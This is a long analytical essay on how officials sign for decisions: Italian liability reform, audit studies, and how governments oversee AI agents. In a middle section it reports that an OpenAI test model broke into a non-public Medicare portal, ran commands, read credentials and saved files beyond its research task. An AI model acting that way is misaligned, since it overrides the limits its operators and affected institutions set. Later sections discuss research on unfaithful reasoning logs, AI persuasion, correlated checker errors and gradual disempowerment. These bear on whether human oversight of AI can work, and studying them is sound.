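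A claimant can rarely prove that an official spent two seconds on a case. ProPublica could report how long Cigna's doctors spent only because it obtained the company's internal records. The burden of proof should therefore be on the department. If it wants to treat a decision as made by a human, it should have to record which documents the official opened and for how long, and produce that record when the claimant asks.

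## Italy: officials who are afraid to sign

Unlike Cigna's doctors, who signed too easily, Italian officials are usually criticized for refusing to sign. An official who loses public money through serious carelessness may have to repay it personally, and many people think this makes officials delay or refuse decisions that would benefit the public. Italians call this reluctance *paura della firma*, the fear of signing. In January 2026, after decades of argument over how much liability officials should bear, Italy cut the amount a careless official can owe.

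### The Court of Auditors

Italy's Court of Auditors audits public bodies and also tries officials who have cost them money. The Court has its own prosecutors, who must bring a case when they have grounds for one (Pignataro 2026, *La legge n. 1 del 2026 e i ridisegnati confini della responsabilità*). They have to show that the official worked for a public body, caused it a loss, and acted intentionally or with gross negligence. This rule is milder than the one for American certifying officers, who are liable even if they were careful. In 1998 the Constitutional Court accepted that parliament could excuse ordinary negligence, so that fear of liability would not slow the administration down.

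The sums can still be ruinous. In a case described in the Corte dei conti's *Ordinanza n. 9/2026* (2026), a Genoa health authority lost €1.35 million in compensation, and the Court's regional judges ordered one person to repay €945,000 of it and another €135,000. *L'amministrazione si difende* (Battini and Decarolis, 2019) describes a far larger claim, in which prosecutors demanded €3.9 billion from former treasury ministers and officials over derivative contracts the state had signed, including nearly €1 billion from Maria Cannata, who managed the national debt. In June 2018 the Court ruled that it had no jurisdiction, and the prosecutors appealed.

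The best-known example of an official who was afraid to proceed also comes from Genoa. The city needed works to stop the Bisagno torrent from flooding, and a losing bidder challenged the contract. The administrative court let the works continue because the public's interest in them outweighed the bidder's. But if the bidder eventually won, the commissioner in charge might have to answer to the Court of Auditors for the compensation paid to it. The commissioner waited for the final ruling, and the works stopped for about three years.

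### Why a liable official refuses

Suppose that approving an application brings a citizen €500 but carries a 1 per cent risk of causing €10,000 of harm. The expected harm is €100, so society gains €400 on average. If the official must pay €5,000 when the harm occurs and receives nothing when it does not, approving costs the official €50 on average. Refusing costs the official nothing, so a self-interested official refuses. Refusing 1,000 such applications would prevent about ten harmful approvals but, on average, leave society €400,000 worse off overall.

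Reducing the penalty may not change the decision. An official who gains nothing by approving would still refuse at €3,000, because the expected loss is €30. In practice, officials have other reasons to approve, such as pride in their work, a manager's targets or the wish to avoid complaints. If those reasons are worth €40 to an official, cutting the penalty from €5,000 to €3,000 lowers the expected loss from €50 to €30, and the official approves.

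Two other changes would work better in this model: penalizing wrongful refusals, so that officials also face a risk when they do nothing, and exempting officials who make proper checks. An official who can check the file and then approve it safely has much less reason to refuse, but only if it is clear in advance which checks are enough.

### The 2020 shield and the 2026 law

Italy tried the first of these changes during the pandemic. Under a 2020 emergency rule, the *scudo erariale* (treasury shield), officials who acted were liable only for intentional harm, while those who failed to act remained liable for gross negligence too. Parliament kept extending the shield, and in 2024 the Constitutional Court accepted it because it was temporary. According to the Italian fire service (Vigili del Fuoco, 2026), the law that followed restored liability for gross negligence after five years, but with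 the clearer definition the Court had asked for.

Tommaso Foti, an MP from the prime minister's party, had proposed that law in December 2023, and it became Law 1 of 7 January 2026. Under *Legge 7 gennaio 2026, n. 1* (Gazzetta Ufficiale, 2026), officials are grossly negligent if they manifestly break the applicable law, misrepresent the facts, assert something the case file indisputably rules out, or deny something it indisputably establishes. Judges must consider how clear the rule was and how inexcusable the breach was. Officials who follow the prevailing case law or the opinion of a competent authority are not grossly negligent.

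The law also caps what a grossly negligent official owes at 30 per cent of the loss or two years' gross pay, whichever is lower. An official earning €40,000 a year would owe at most €30,000 for a €100,000 loss and €80,000 for a €1 million loss. The cap does not protect officials who acted intentionally or enriched themselves. The new rules also apply to pending cases, according to DLA Piper's *Court of Auditors' authority reform enacted* (2026). If they apply to the Genoa health case, the €945,000 award would fall to €405,000 at most, and probably much further, since few public servants earn €200,000 a year.

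Anyone who takes a post managing public money must first buy insurance against losses caused by gross negligence. *Tetto alla responsabilità, controllo preventivo, funzione consultiva e ritardi Pnrr* (Sparano, 2026) reports that parliament soon postponed this duty to 1 January 2027. In the model above, insurance replaces the €5,000 risk with a yearly premium that is the same whether the official approves a thousand applications or none. This removes the official's financial reason to refuse applications and most of the financial reason to be careful. Insurers could restore some of the reason to be careful by raising premiums after a claim, as they do for drivers.

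An official responsible for a delay of more than 10 per cent in a project under Italy's EU-funded recovery plan can be fined between €150 and two years' pay. Public bodies can ask the Court's opinion on recovery projects worth at least €1 million. If the Court does not reply within 30 days, an official can follow the solution the body proposed without risking a finding of gross negligence.

The law also protects politicians. It presumes that they approved a measure in good faith if the technical or administrative offices proposed or signed it and nobody gave a formal opinion against it. Scott Morrison relied on much the same defence over Robodebt, where his officials had withdrawn their written objection. The Italian rule gives formal objections legal force, but politicians therefore have a reason to discourage them.

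### The argument over the reform

According to Pignataro, the reformers wanted to protect officials from overzealous prosecution and stop fear from paralysing the administration. In this view, an official who decides nothing is a greater danger than one who makes an honest mistake. The Constitutional Court had already described such "defensive bureaucracy" in 2022, and in 2024 it observed that officials who must choose among many options by a deadline will inevitably make more errors. Pignataro thinks the law has weak points but is reasonable overall.

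Guido Carlino, the president of the Court of Auditors, attacked the law as soon as the Senate approved it in December 2025. In an interview with *Corriere della Sera*, summarised by LaPresse, he objected that the public would bear any loss above the cap and that a smaller penalty would deter less. He thought the cap especially generous to private firms that receive public funds, and feared that the new exemptions would let unlawful measures through without anyone being responsible. He blamed the fear of signing mainly on complicated rules and poor training.

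He is right about who bears the loss, but the cap probably costs the treasury less than it appears to, since most officials could never have repaid €945,000. His point about deterrence is stronger, especially once insurers start paying. Rebecchi (2026), one of the Court's regional prosecutors, confirms in *Relazione del Procuratore regionale* that the law was already affecting which claims prosecutors could bring and how large they were.

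In February 2026 the Court's judges in Puglia asked the Constitutional Court to rule on the definition of gross negligence, because it fits people who sign documents but not people who do physical work. A surgeon who makes a terrible mistake may not have broken a clear legal rule or misstated anything in a file. The judges thought a law meant to reassure bureaucrats was therefore shielding careless doctors. The Genoa health case has since gone to the Constitutional Court as well.

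According to the commentary *Alla Corte costituzionale la responsabilità amministrativo contabile ridimensionata*, officials are now held liable under rules written for the civil liability of judges. Rivosecchi (2026), in *Stato costituzionale e separazione dei poteri alla prova della riforma*, warns that the attempt to define gross negligence may create new uncertainty. If he is right, the reform could increase the fear it was meant to reduce, because officials would again be unable to tell which decisions are safe.

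### What the evidence shows about liability

The most direct evidence comes from Battini and Decarolis's study, known in English as *Defensive Administration*. They looked first at insurance, which officials had to pay for themselves if they wanted it, because a 2008 law had barred public bodies from insuring their staff against these claims. In April 2018 the researchers collected quotes for 39,568 combinations of job and policy from a comparison website. The median premium was about €300 a year, and raising the cover from €250,000 to €5 million only doubled the price, from just under €200 to nearly €400.

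This market suggests that some officials worry about liability, but the prices suggest that insurers do not expect to pay often. If the average claim cost €30,000, a €300 premium could cover at most one claim a year for every hundred policyholders. The researchers had no data on how many officials bought a policy, so the quotes cannot show how widespread the worry is.

They then measured delay in public works as the time between the end of a project's design and the start of its tender, when an official can wait or collect opinions as protection. Across 16,537 projects, this gap was on average three times as long as planned. They compared the delays with the number of liability rulings issued by the Court's regional sections. Because a busy year for contracts could increase both delays and rulings, they used changes in the Court's regional staffing between 2012 and 2017 to isolate the effect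 of the rulings. More rulings went with longer delays, but the effect was small.

Of the work covered here, this study comes closest to measuring the fear of signing. Its two main limits are that missing or faulty dates excluded nearly four-fifths of the projects in the database, and that it can't show whether a delay was wasteful or gave an official time to find a mistake. The small effect also suggests that liability explains only a little of why Italian tenders are so slow.

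In *Defensive Behaviour and Bad Regulation*, Di Donato offers the rival explanation that Carlino favours, which is that officials are cautious because the rules are numerous, vague and constantly changing. He adds that courts rarely hold officials liable, but officials remember the cases that reach the newspapers and overestimate the danger. They would probably remember a €1 billion claim against one official. If he is right, a lower cap will do little until officials believe they are safe.

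Evidence from Chile concerns audits rather than repayment. In 2011 and 2012 the national comptroller chose which public bodies to audit partly by a secret score with cut-off points. *Distortion by Audit* (Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz, 2023) compared bodies just above a cut-off with otherwise similar bodies just below it. Those above it were about 16 to 19 percentage points more likely to be audited. The share of their spending that went through open auctions was 7 to 9 percentage points lower, and they bought more from suppliers they had chosen directly. More than half of that shift came from purchases justified as emergencies, the excuse that is hardest to disprove.

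The comptroller had wanted more auctions. But its auditors had 53 possible checks for auctions, compared with four to seven for direct contracts, and they found about twice as many faults in auctions. Officers could avoid criticism by choosing direct contracts, the less transparent method.

The comparison is a good one, but crossing a cut-off changed the chance of an audit too little to give a reliable estimate of a single audit's effect. The researchers also surveyed 213 procurement officers. Formal penalties were relatively rare, yet 73 per cent thought the overall consequences of a detected fault, including embarrassment and career damage, were at least as bad as losing 5 per cent of the next year's income. Italy's cap removes neither embarrassment nor career damage, so an official there might still prefer to avoid an investigation.

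*The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (Bandiera, Best and colleagues, 2020) reports a two-year experiment with 600 procurement officers in 26 districts of Punjab, Pakistan. Officers normally needed approval from a separate office before they could pay a supplier, and that office could keep demanding more documents. The researchers gave randomly chosen officers more autonomy by fixing the list of documents the office could require and providing a cash fund of 100,000 rupees (about $1,000) that the officers could spend without prior approval.

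Giving officials autonomy cut the prices they paid for ordinary goods, such as printing paper, by 9 per cent without reducing quality. Bonuses of up to two months' salary cut prices by 3 per cent, which might have been chance. Autonomy cut prices by up to 20 per cent where the approving office tended to leave approvals until the end of the financial year, but made no difference where the office approved promptly. This comparison is more tentative because the researchers had not planned it in advance.

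The experiment changed who approves a purchase, but officers could still be punished for breaking the rules, so it does not show that less liability would cut prices. It does show that an extra signature can raise costs when the person giving it has no reason to hurry. Before the experiment, officers had said that incomplete paperwork would damage their careers more than overpaying would. A government that adds a human approver to an AI system should watch for approvers who delay and for officials who put paperwork ahead of good decisions.

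### When an AI makes a recommendation

An AI system's recommendation changes which choice is safest for the official. If the system recommends refusing the application in the model above, the official has even more reason to refuse. An American certifying officer would likewise have even more reason to refuse a payment that an AI check had flagged.

Now suppose that the system recommends approval, but the official notices something that raises the risk to 20 per cent. The expected harm is then €2,000, so the official ought to refuse. But if the agency punishes people only for departing from the system, approving is the safe choice for the official. Liability that made the official too cautious without an AI now leads the official to follow the AI's recommendation, even when that is reckless.

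How strongly it does so depends on two penalties. Let *F* be the penalty for following a recommendation that turns out to be wrong, and *D* the penalty for departing from one that turns out to be right. If the official thinks the recommendation has a probability *r* of being wrong, the expected penalty is *r* × *F* for following it and (1 − *r*) × *D* for departing from it. The official departs from it only if *r* is greater than *D* ÷ (*F* + *D*).

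| Penalty for following a wrong recommendation | Penalty for departing from a right one | How sure the official must be that the AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| €5,000 | €5,000 | More than 50% |
| €2,500 | €5,000 | More than 67% |
| €500 | €5,000 | More than 91% |
| Nothing | €5,000 | Never departs |

In the last row, the signature gives the public no protection, because the official would sign whatever the system recommended. Raising *D* makes things worse in every row except the last, where they cannot get worse. An agency could make the two penalties equal by judging officials on whether the decision was right, regardless of what the system recommended.

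Italian procurement officials may already gain from giving up discretion. Battini and Decarolis found that officials who more often used a tender method that in effect picks the winner by lottery were about 3 per cent less likely to be reported for abuse of office. The method is inefficient and vulnerable to collusion between bidders, but nobody can accuse the official of favouritism. This is only a correlation, and the method may simply offer fewer opportunities for abuse.

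An official who signs an AI-drafted decision containing a fact that the file clearly disproves would seem to be grossly negligent under the 2026 law's new definition. Officials therefore have good reason to check the facts, but less reason to question the system's judgement, since a poor judgement need not break any clear rule. An official might also argue that a ministry's approval of the system amounts to a favourable opinion from a competent authority. The law does not settle whether it does.

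### Britain's Public Office (Accountability) Bill

While Italy has been reducing officials' exposure, Britain has been planning to increase it. In September 2025 the government introduced the Public Office (Accountability) Bill, which campaigners call the Hillsborough Law after the 1989 football stadium disaster that killed 97 Liverpool supporters and that police falsely blamed on the fans. The bill would impose a duty of candour on public bodies and officials, requiring them to be open and truthful with inquiries and inquests. Deliberate or reckless breaches would be a crime. The bill would also create an offence of misleading the public and put the common-law offence of misconduct in public office into statute.

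In January 2026 the government postponed the bill's remaining debates in the House of Commons after bereaved families and MPs objected to how the duty would apply to the intelligence services.

Unlike Italy's liability for losses, the duty of candour would punish officials for hiding mistakes, as Serena Wilson did when she left legal advice about Robodebt out of a reply to the Ombudsman. An official who honestly approves an application that turns out badly would have nothing to fear from the duty, so it should not make refusing safer than approving. But one of the proposed misconduct offences covers failing in a duty to prevent death or serious injury. An official could commit it through a bad decision as well as a cover-up, so it might produce some of the caution that Italy is trying to reduce.

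Criminal penalties may also make staff less willing to report their own errors early, as the safety research discussed in Finland suggests. For AI, though, a duty of candour would be valuable, because an official who had signed for a faulty system would have to tell an inquiry what they knew about its faults and when they knew it, even if no one asked.

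## Sign-off when the AI knows more than the signatory

A certifying officer or an insurer's doctor signs for a result, such as a payment or a refusal. Governments are now introducing AI agents, which pursue a goal through a series of steps and operate other software along the way. An agent could open a claimant's file, ask for a missing payslip, update the record and send a letter before anyone looked at its work. The OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government (2026) warns in *Governing with agentic AI* that the technology is developing faster than the arrangements for governing it.

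### What governments are handing to agents

The United Arab Emirates' cabinet announced in 2026 that half of the federal government's sectors, services and operations would move to AI agents within two years. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* quotes the prime minister's description of the aim as "autonomous execution and decision-making". The government will judge ministers and directors general partly on how fast they adopt the technology, which gives them little reason to hold an agent back. The announcement contains no rule about which actions need a human's approval.

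Canada is much more cautious. Under the federal government's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, a person should confirm any action that changes something, such as sending, approving or spending, unless its likely effect is demonstrably low and it is trivial to reverse. The agent's designated owner stays accountable even when the agent acts alone within its permissions. If an owner leaves and nobody takes over, the department should pause or deactivate the agent.

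Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (2026) published its rules for AI agents on 4 June. Agencies must make a human accountable for an agent's decisions, which may include those it reaches over several steps without anyone's involvement. Agencies need not approve each action and may use a "human-on-the-loop" model, in which the system runs by itself while people watch and step in when necessary.

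*AI Insights Integrated Agents*, guidance from the UK government's technology department (DSIT), rules out critical decisions by agents "without human expert insight". The government also plans agents that act for citizens, for example by registering someone who has moved house with a new doctor, and could offer them across the country from late 2027. Downs explains in *What human agency can teach us about designing agentic AI systems* that such agents would act with the user's permission. The citizen would then approve the action, and may know less about the system than any official.

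American officials disagree about whether human approval is still practical. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) quotes Rudolf Rojas, an IT manager at the Department of Agriculture, who says the government no longer has the staff for it. He would let agents run alone only with minimal privileges and on closely monitored networks. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, wants to keep humans involved, and compares using AI to giving a gun to a child, where "you are still responsible for the consequences". The government is also preparing for agents that deal with agencies on citizens' behalf. MeriTalk's *Gleason Envisions AI Agent-Assisted Government Services* reports that Amy Gleason, who runs the U.S. DOGE Service, worries that people who give an agent their login give it all their access, even if they want it to do only a few things.

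### The Medicare portal

These rules cover agents that a government or a citizen has chosen to use, so none of them would have covered the agent that entered an Australian government system on 18 June 2026. OpenAI had asked an unreleased model it was testing to research public spending on medicines for skin diseases in the state of Victoria. When the model had trouble getting the figures, it broke into a non-public part of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano* reports that the model ran commands there, read internal files and credentials, and saved files of its own. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records.

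According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, OpenAI learned of the breach in August and told the government on 10 September by emailing a publicly available address. On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary committee in Sydney. Members asked why OpenAI had not contacted ministers. Kwon said staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and wanted to reach their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email.

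No Australian official had signed for this agent, and nobody had authorised what it did. Parliament still got an explanation, because it could question a senior person from the company. Kwon said that the company now notifies the people affected before it fully understands an incident, and that it had told the New South Wales government about another breach within 48 hours.

The company will probably not be punished. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a copy of a news report, says the police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review. It will create a regulator and require AI companies to report hacks, according to Stanciuc's *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident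 Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that the government will also consider making it an offence to fail to prevent AI from causing harm.

### More work than anyone can read

Agents increase the number of things that people must approve, and the best recent evidence of how reviewers respond comes from software. Many companies expect a second engineer to review each code change, which is a form of sign-off. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized company whose technology chief asked engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026 they were proposing about three times as many changes as in early 2025, but the number of reviewers had grown by only half. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that any human commented on fell from about 39 to 21 per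 cent. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, and handled most of the extra work by approving roughly twice as many changes without comment as before.

The company did not obviously suffer. Engineers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, though the researchers caution that this measure misses many defects. Government might find it harder to notice its errors, because faulty software often crashes or annoys a paying customer, whereas a wrongly refused claimant may give up. But the company was unusually enthusiastic about AI, and an agency that must give reasons for its decisions might keep more human review than the company did.

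Agencies will also receive more cases, because citizens can use AI too. *Flood warning*, an opinion piece in Computer Weekly, estimates that an AI agent could have prepared and submitted one appeal against a council tax band for about 12p. Appeals over British benefits have risen by more than 60 per cent since 2022, when the first AI tools for claimants appeared, though the rise may have other causes. In South Korea, a government assistant handled 30 million conversations in just over three months of 2026, and about 55 per cent of its users went on to apply for a service it had recommended, according to Cognizant's *AI and the future of public services under fiscal pressure* (2026), a vendor's blog.

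More time for each case would not help a signatory who cannot follow the AI's work. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that 79 per cent of the developers it surveyed used AI to understand code changes or guide their reviews. 89 per cent also checked whether AI comments on the changes were valid, so using AI this way is not necessarily careless. A developer can run the code to check an explanation. An official can check a benefit calculation in a similar way, but not a prediction that a family will harm a child.

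Officials may also lose the ability to check the AI's work. Canada's government warns its staff that handing decisions to agents can weaken their skills, and suggests that experts occasionally do the agent's work by hand and compare the results. This makes sense for applications and letters, but people could not repeat some of the largest tasks. For example, OpenAI is using AI models to search about 50 petabytes of its own records for incidents like the Medicare breach, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day.

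### Explanations and the cost of disagreeing

An official who cannot reconstruct a decision will probably ask the system to explain it. The Digital Transformation Agency suggests that Australian agencies record the reasoning that a language model writes out before it answers, and prompt the model to "think step-by-step" so that there is something to record. But the written reasoning may leave out what determined the answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, the written reasoning of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. That model is now old, and newer ones may do better or worse, but an official still could not tell from the log alone whether it was complete.

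An explanation can also be too convincing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with 56 leading competitive debaters, four of them world champions, at changing people's views on policy questions in text chats. The AI moved people's agreement 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than the debaters did. Coaching the debaters narrowed the gap, but it disappeared only when the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a person. The AI's normal messages averaged about 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters.

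These results apply only partly to officials. The people persuaded were members of the public, the chats lasted about 14 minutes, and the researchers had instructed the AI to persuade. Officials have a file to check the claims against and a duty to check them. But knowledge gave only limited protection in the experiments, since AI still beat human persuaders by 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue. An agency's system might also have some of this effect without being told to persuade, by producing a long, fluent explanation full of facts. The agency could limit the length of explanations and have officials record their own view before they read one.

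Even an official who sees through a poor explanation may be wise not to override the system. Suppose that each case has two possible answers, that the AI is right in 99 per cent of cases and the official in 90 per cent, and that their mistakes are unrelated. In 10,000 cases:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Official right | 8,910 | 90 |
| Official wrong | 990 | 10 |

They disagree in 1,080 cases, and the official is right in only 90 of them, or one in twelve. More generally, if the AI's accuracy is *a* and the official's is *h*, the chance that the official is right when they disagree is

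*h*(1 − *a*) ÷ [*h*(1 − *a*) + *a*(1 − *h*)]

An official who overrode the AI in every disagreement would make 990 new mistakes while correcting 90. An official who understood this would always defer, so the signature would add nothing to the decision. This official would defer because it is more accurate, without any fear of punishment or automation bias in the usual sense.

The disagreements are still useful. If a specialist examined all 1,080 disagreements and got 95 per cent right, 54 mistakes would remain. Adding the 10 cases in which the AI and the official were both wrong gives 64 mistakes, compared with 100 if everyone followed the AI. Officials should therefore be able to send a case for a second look without having to prove the system wrong. The calculation also changes when the official knows something that the system does not, such as what a claimant's home looks like. It is unclear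 how often agencies penalise officials for overriding a system, but the Emirati assessments at least reward following it.

### The responsibility gap

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that we can fairly hold people responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control what it does. The manufacturer or operator of an ordinary machine can do this, but a system that keeps learning while in use may start to behave in ways that neither could have predicted. Matthias concluded that society must either stop using such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that sometimes nobody can fairly be held responsible. If he is right, a signature on an agent's decision is the kind of fiction that Finland's Constitutional Law Committee rejected.

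One common reply is that somebody chose to use the system and is responsible for that choice, just as the owner of a dangerous dog is responsible for letting it off the lead, even without knowing whom it will bite. This argument works well for a reckless deployment but is less convincing when an agency has tested a system carefully, limited what it can do, and still caused a harm that nobody foresaw.

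Daniel Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) replies more broadly that responsibility takes several forms and people can find ways to hold one another responsible even when a machine was involved. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens came closest to the proposal for named signatories in a 2015 article on autonomous weapons. They argued that a person of sufficiently high standing can accept responsibility in advance for what the machines do, even with no other causal connection to it. In 2022, Maximilian Kiener rejected this version but defended a weaker one, in which people can make themselves morally answerable for harm that AI causes, even after it has happened. Kwon's appearance in Sydney resembled this, since he answered questions about the breach without anyone having to show that he had caused it.

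Matthias's argument is therefore much stronger against personal liability than against answerability. It would be unfair to fine or imprison a careful official for something nobody could have predicted, but it is fair to require the official to explain why the agency used the system and what the agency has done for the people affected. Agencies can also narrow the gap by using a fixed version of a system, which at least stops it from learning new behaviour after testing.

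### Losing influence while formally in charge

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that states and economies serve people partly because they need people. A government depends on taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, so it has to keep them reasonably content, and its staff can object or refuse. If AI gradually does this work instead, that dependence weakens, and people may lose influence even if no AI seizes power and nobody decides that they should. Elections, ministers and signatures could all remain but have less and less effect on what happens.

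The code-review figures fit this account on a small scale. Engineers still reviewed changes, but they looked closely at a smaller share each year, and the number of reversals gave the company no reason to change this. Competition could have a similar effect in a government. A department that insisted on careful human approval would look slow beside one that did not, and ministers might promote the managers who approved most readily.

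One objection to Kulveit and colleagues is that AI could also give people more influence. A minister without time to read 51 budget proposals could have a system compare each one with earlier legal advice and flag any objection that had disappeared. This would give the minister more control over the department than before, provided that the system was reliable and the minister asked for the comparison. Robodebt suggests that some ministers would not ask. A single company's figures also cannot show that people would keep losing influence until they could not reverse the loss.

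### Why a person who does not understand may still matter

Defenders of named signatories can point out that people in charge have never fully understood what they sign for. No Home Secretary has read every letter, yet the British convention still requires the minister to explain errors. Signatories who expect to be questioned about a decision have a reason to ask about it before they sign. Parliament or voters can dismiss a minister, and a successor can then change course. Naming a signatory also gives someone the authority to approve. James Lowe of Anthropic, which sells AI to governments, complains in Government Transformation's *Scaling Agentic AI in Government* that fragmented approval structures hold agents back. Having a single owner would reduce that fragmentation.

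The comparison with ministers is imperfect because ministers rely on officials who have something to lose. An official who misleads a minister may be dismissed or disgraced, and an inquiry can question several officials separately and compare their accounts. Nobody can discipline or question an AI system in the same way. But an agency can test a system on 10,000 cases before relying on it, or give it the same case repeatedly with one fact changed, which would be impractical with an official. A signatory who does not understand the system's reasoning can still insist on these tests, read the results and refuse to sign until they are good enough.

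So the defence works only for signatories with enough authority to order tests and stop the system. A government could question and dismiss junior staff, such as Shenzhen's guardians, without learning much or changing anything.

### Changing what people sign for

A signatory could approve an agent's goals and limits instead of its decisions. Canada's guidance leans this way, since it tells departments to restrict an agent's data, tools and permissions from the start. An owner can understand "this agent may draft letters but not send them" without understanding how it drafts. But a harmless goal and a sensible limit can still lead to something that nobody would have approved. OpenAI's agent was only supposed to find some spending figures. The Canadian guide describes an agent that staff intended only to draft replies to the public. It worked in a ticketing system where certain actions automatically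 closed the case, so some people received incomplete service. Software that blocks forbidden actions would help, but only against actions the signatory has thought to forbid.

Having other AI systems check decisions independently would deal with the volume of decisions, and some evidence suggests it can help people who know less than the AI. In a 2024 experiment by Khan, Hughes and colleagues, people answered questions about stories they had not read. Two AI models that had read the stories argued for opposite answers. People who saw these arguments were right 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for people who had no such help. An official could similarly read one system's case for refusing a claim and another's case for paying it.

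However, the checkers may make the same mistakes as the system they check. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, and the larger, more accurate models had especially similar errors. If an agent makes 100 mistakes, an unrelated checker that catches 90 per cent misses 10, but a checker prone to half of the same mistakes misses at least 50. The official would see both systems agree on the mistakes the checker missed.

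A board made up of a lawyer, an engineer and someone who knows the claimants could sign instead of an individual. Together, its members might understand more than any one signatory could, and a colleague's support makes it easier to refuse to sign. But each member can assume that another has checked the difficult part. The political scientist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in 1980, and Robodebt's two departments had the same problem without a board. Finland's rule that board members answer for the decisions they supported would reduce the problem if the board records each member's vote and reasons.

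Under strict liability, the agency would pay for any harm its AI caused, even if nobody had been careless. Victims would not have to prove who was at fault, so the responsibility gap would not affect their compensation. An insurer could cover the cost, and would then have a reason to inspect the system. Australia's proposed offence might work a little differently. Under its existing offence of failing to prevent foreign bribery, a company is liable for a bribe by someone acting for it unless it can show that it had adequate procedures to prevent one.

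This kind of liability depends on somebody noticing the harm. Suppose a system wrongly refuses 1,000 people £600 each, and 5 per cent of them complain, which is the share of patients Cigna expected to appeal. The agency pays out £30,000 and keeps £570,000, and its insurer bases the premium on the claims it receives. To correct this, the agency would have to search for similar cases after every successful complaint and pay those people without waiting for them to ask. Under Australia's plans, companies that promptly report incidents can expect some protection from penalties, which is another way to uncover hidden harm.

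Finally, governments could reserve certain decisions for humans, as the European Parliament wanted for policing and the courts. Few people would want an AI to make the final decision to take a child from its parents. But if the AI is more accurate, reserving the decision for a human means accepting more mistakes. In the example above, the official deciding alone makes 1,000 mistakes and the AI makes 100, so reserving the decision would wrong 900 more people.

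That objection assumes that somebody has measured the accuracy. Nobody can measure it for many of the decisions people most want to reserve for humans, because no later event shows whether the parents would have improved or whether a prisoner deserved a shorter term. That makes reserving them easier to justify. But reserving a decision protects little if the official knows the family only through the AI's summary, so the official would also have to meet the family or read the original file before seeing the AI's recommendation.
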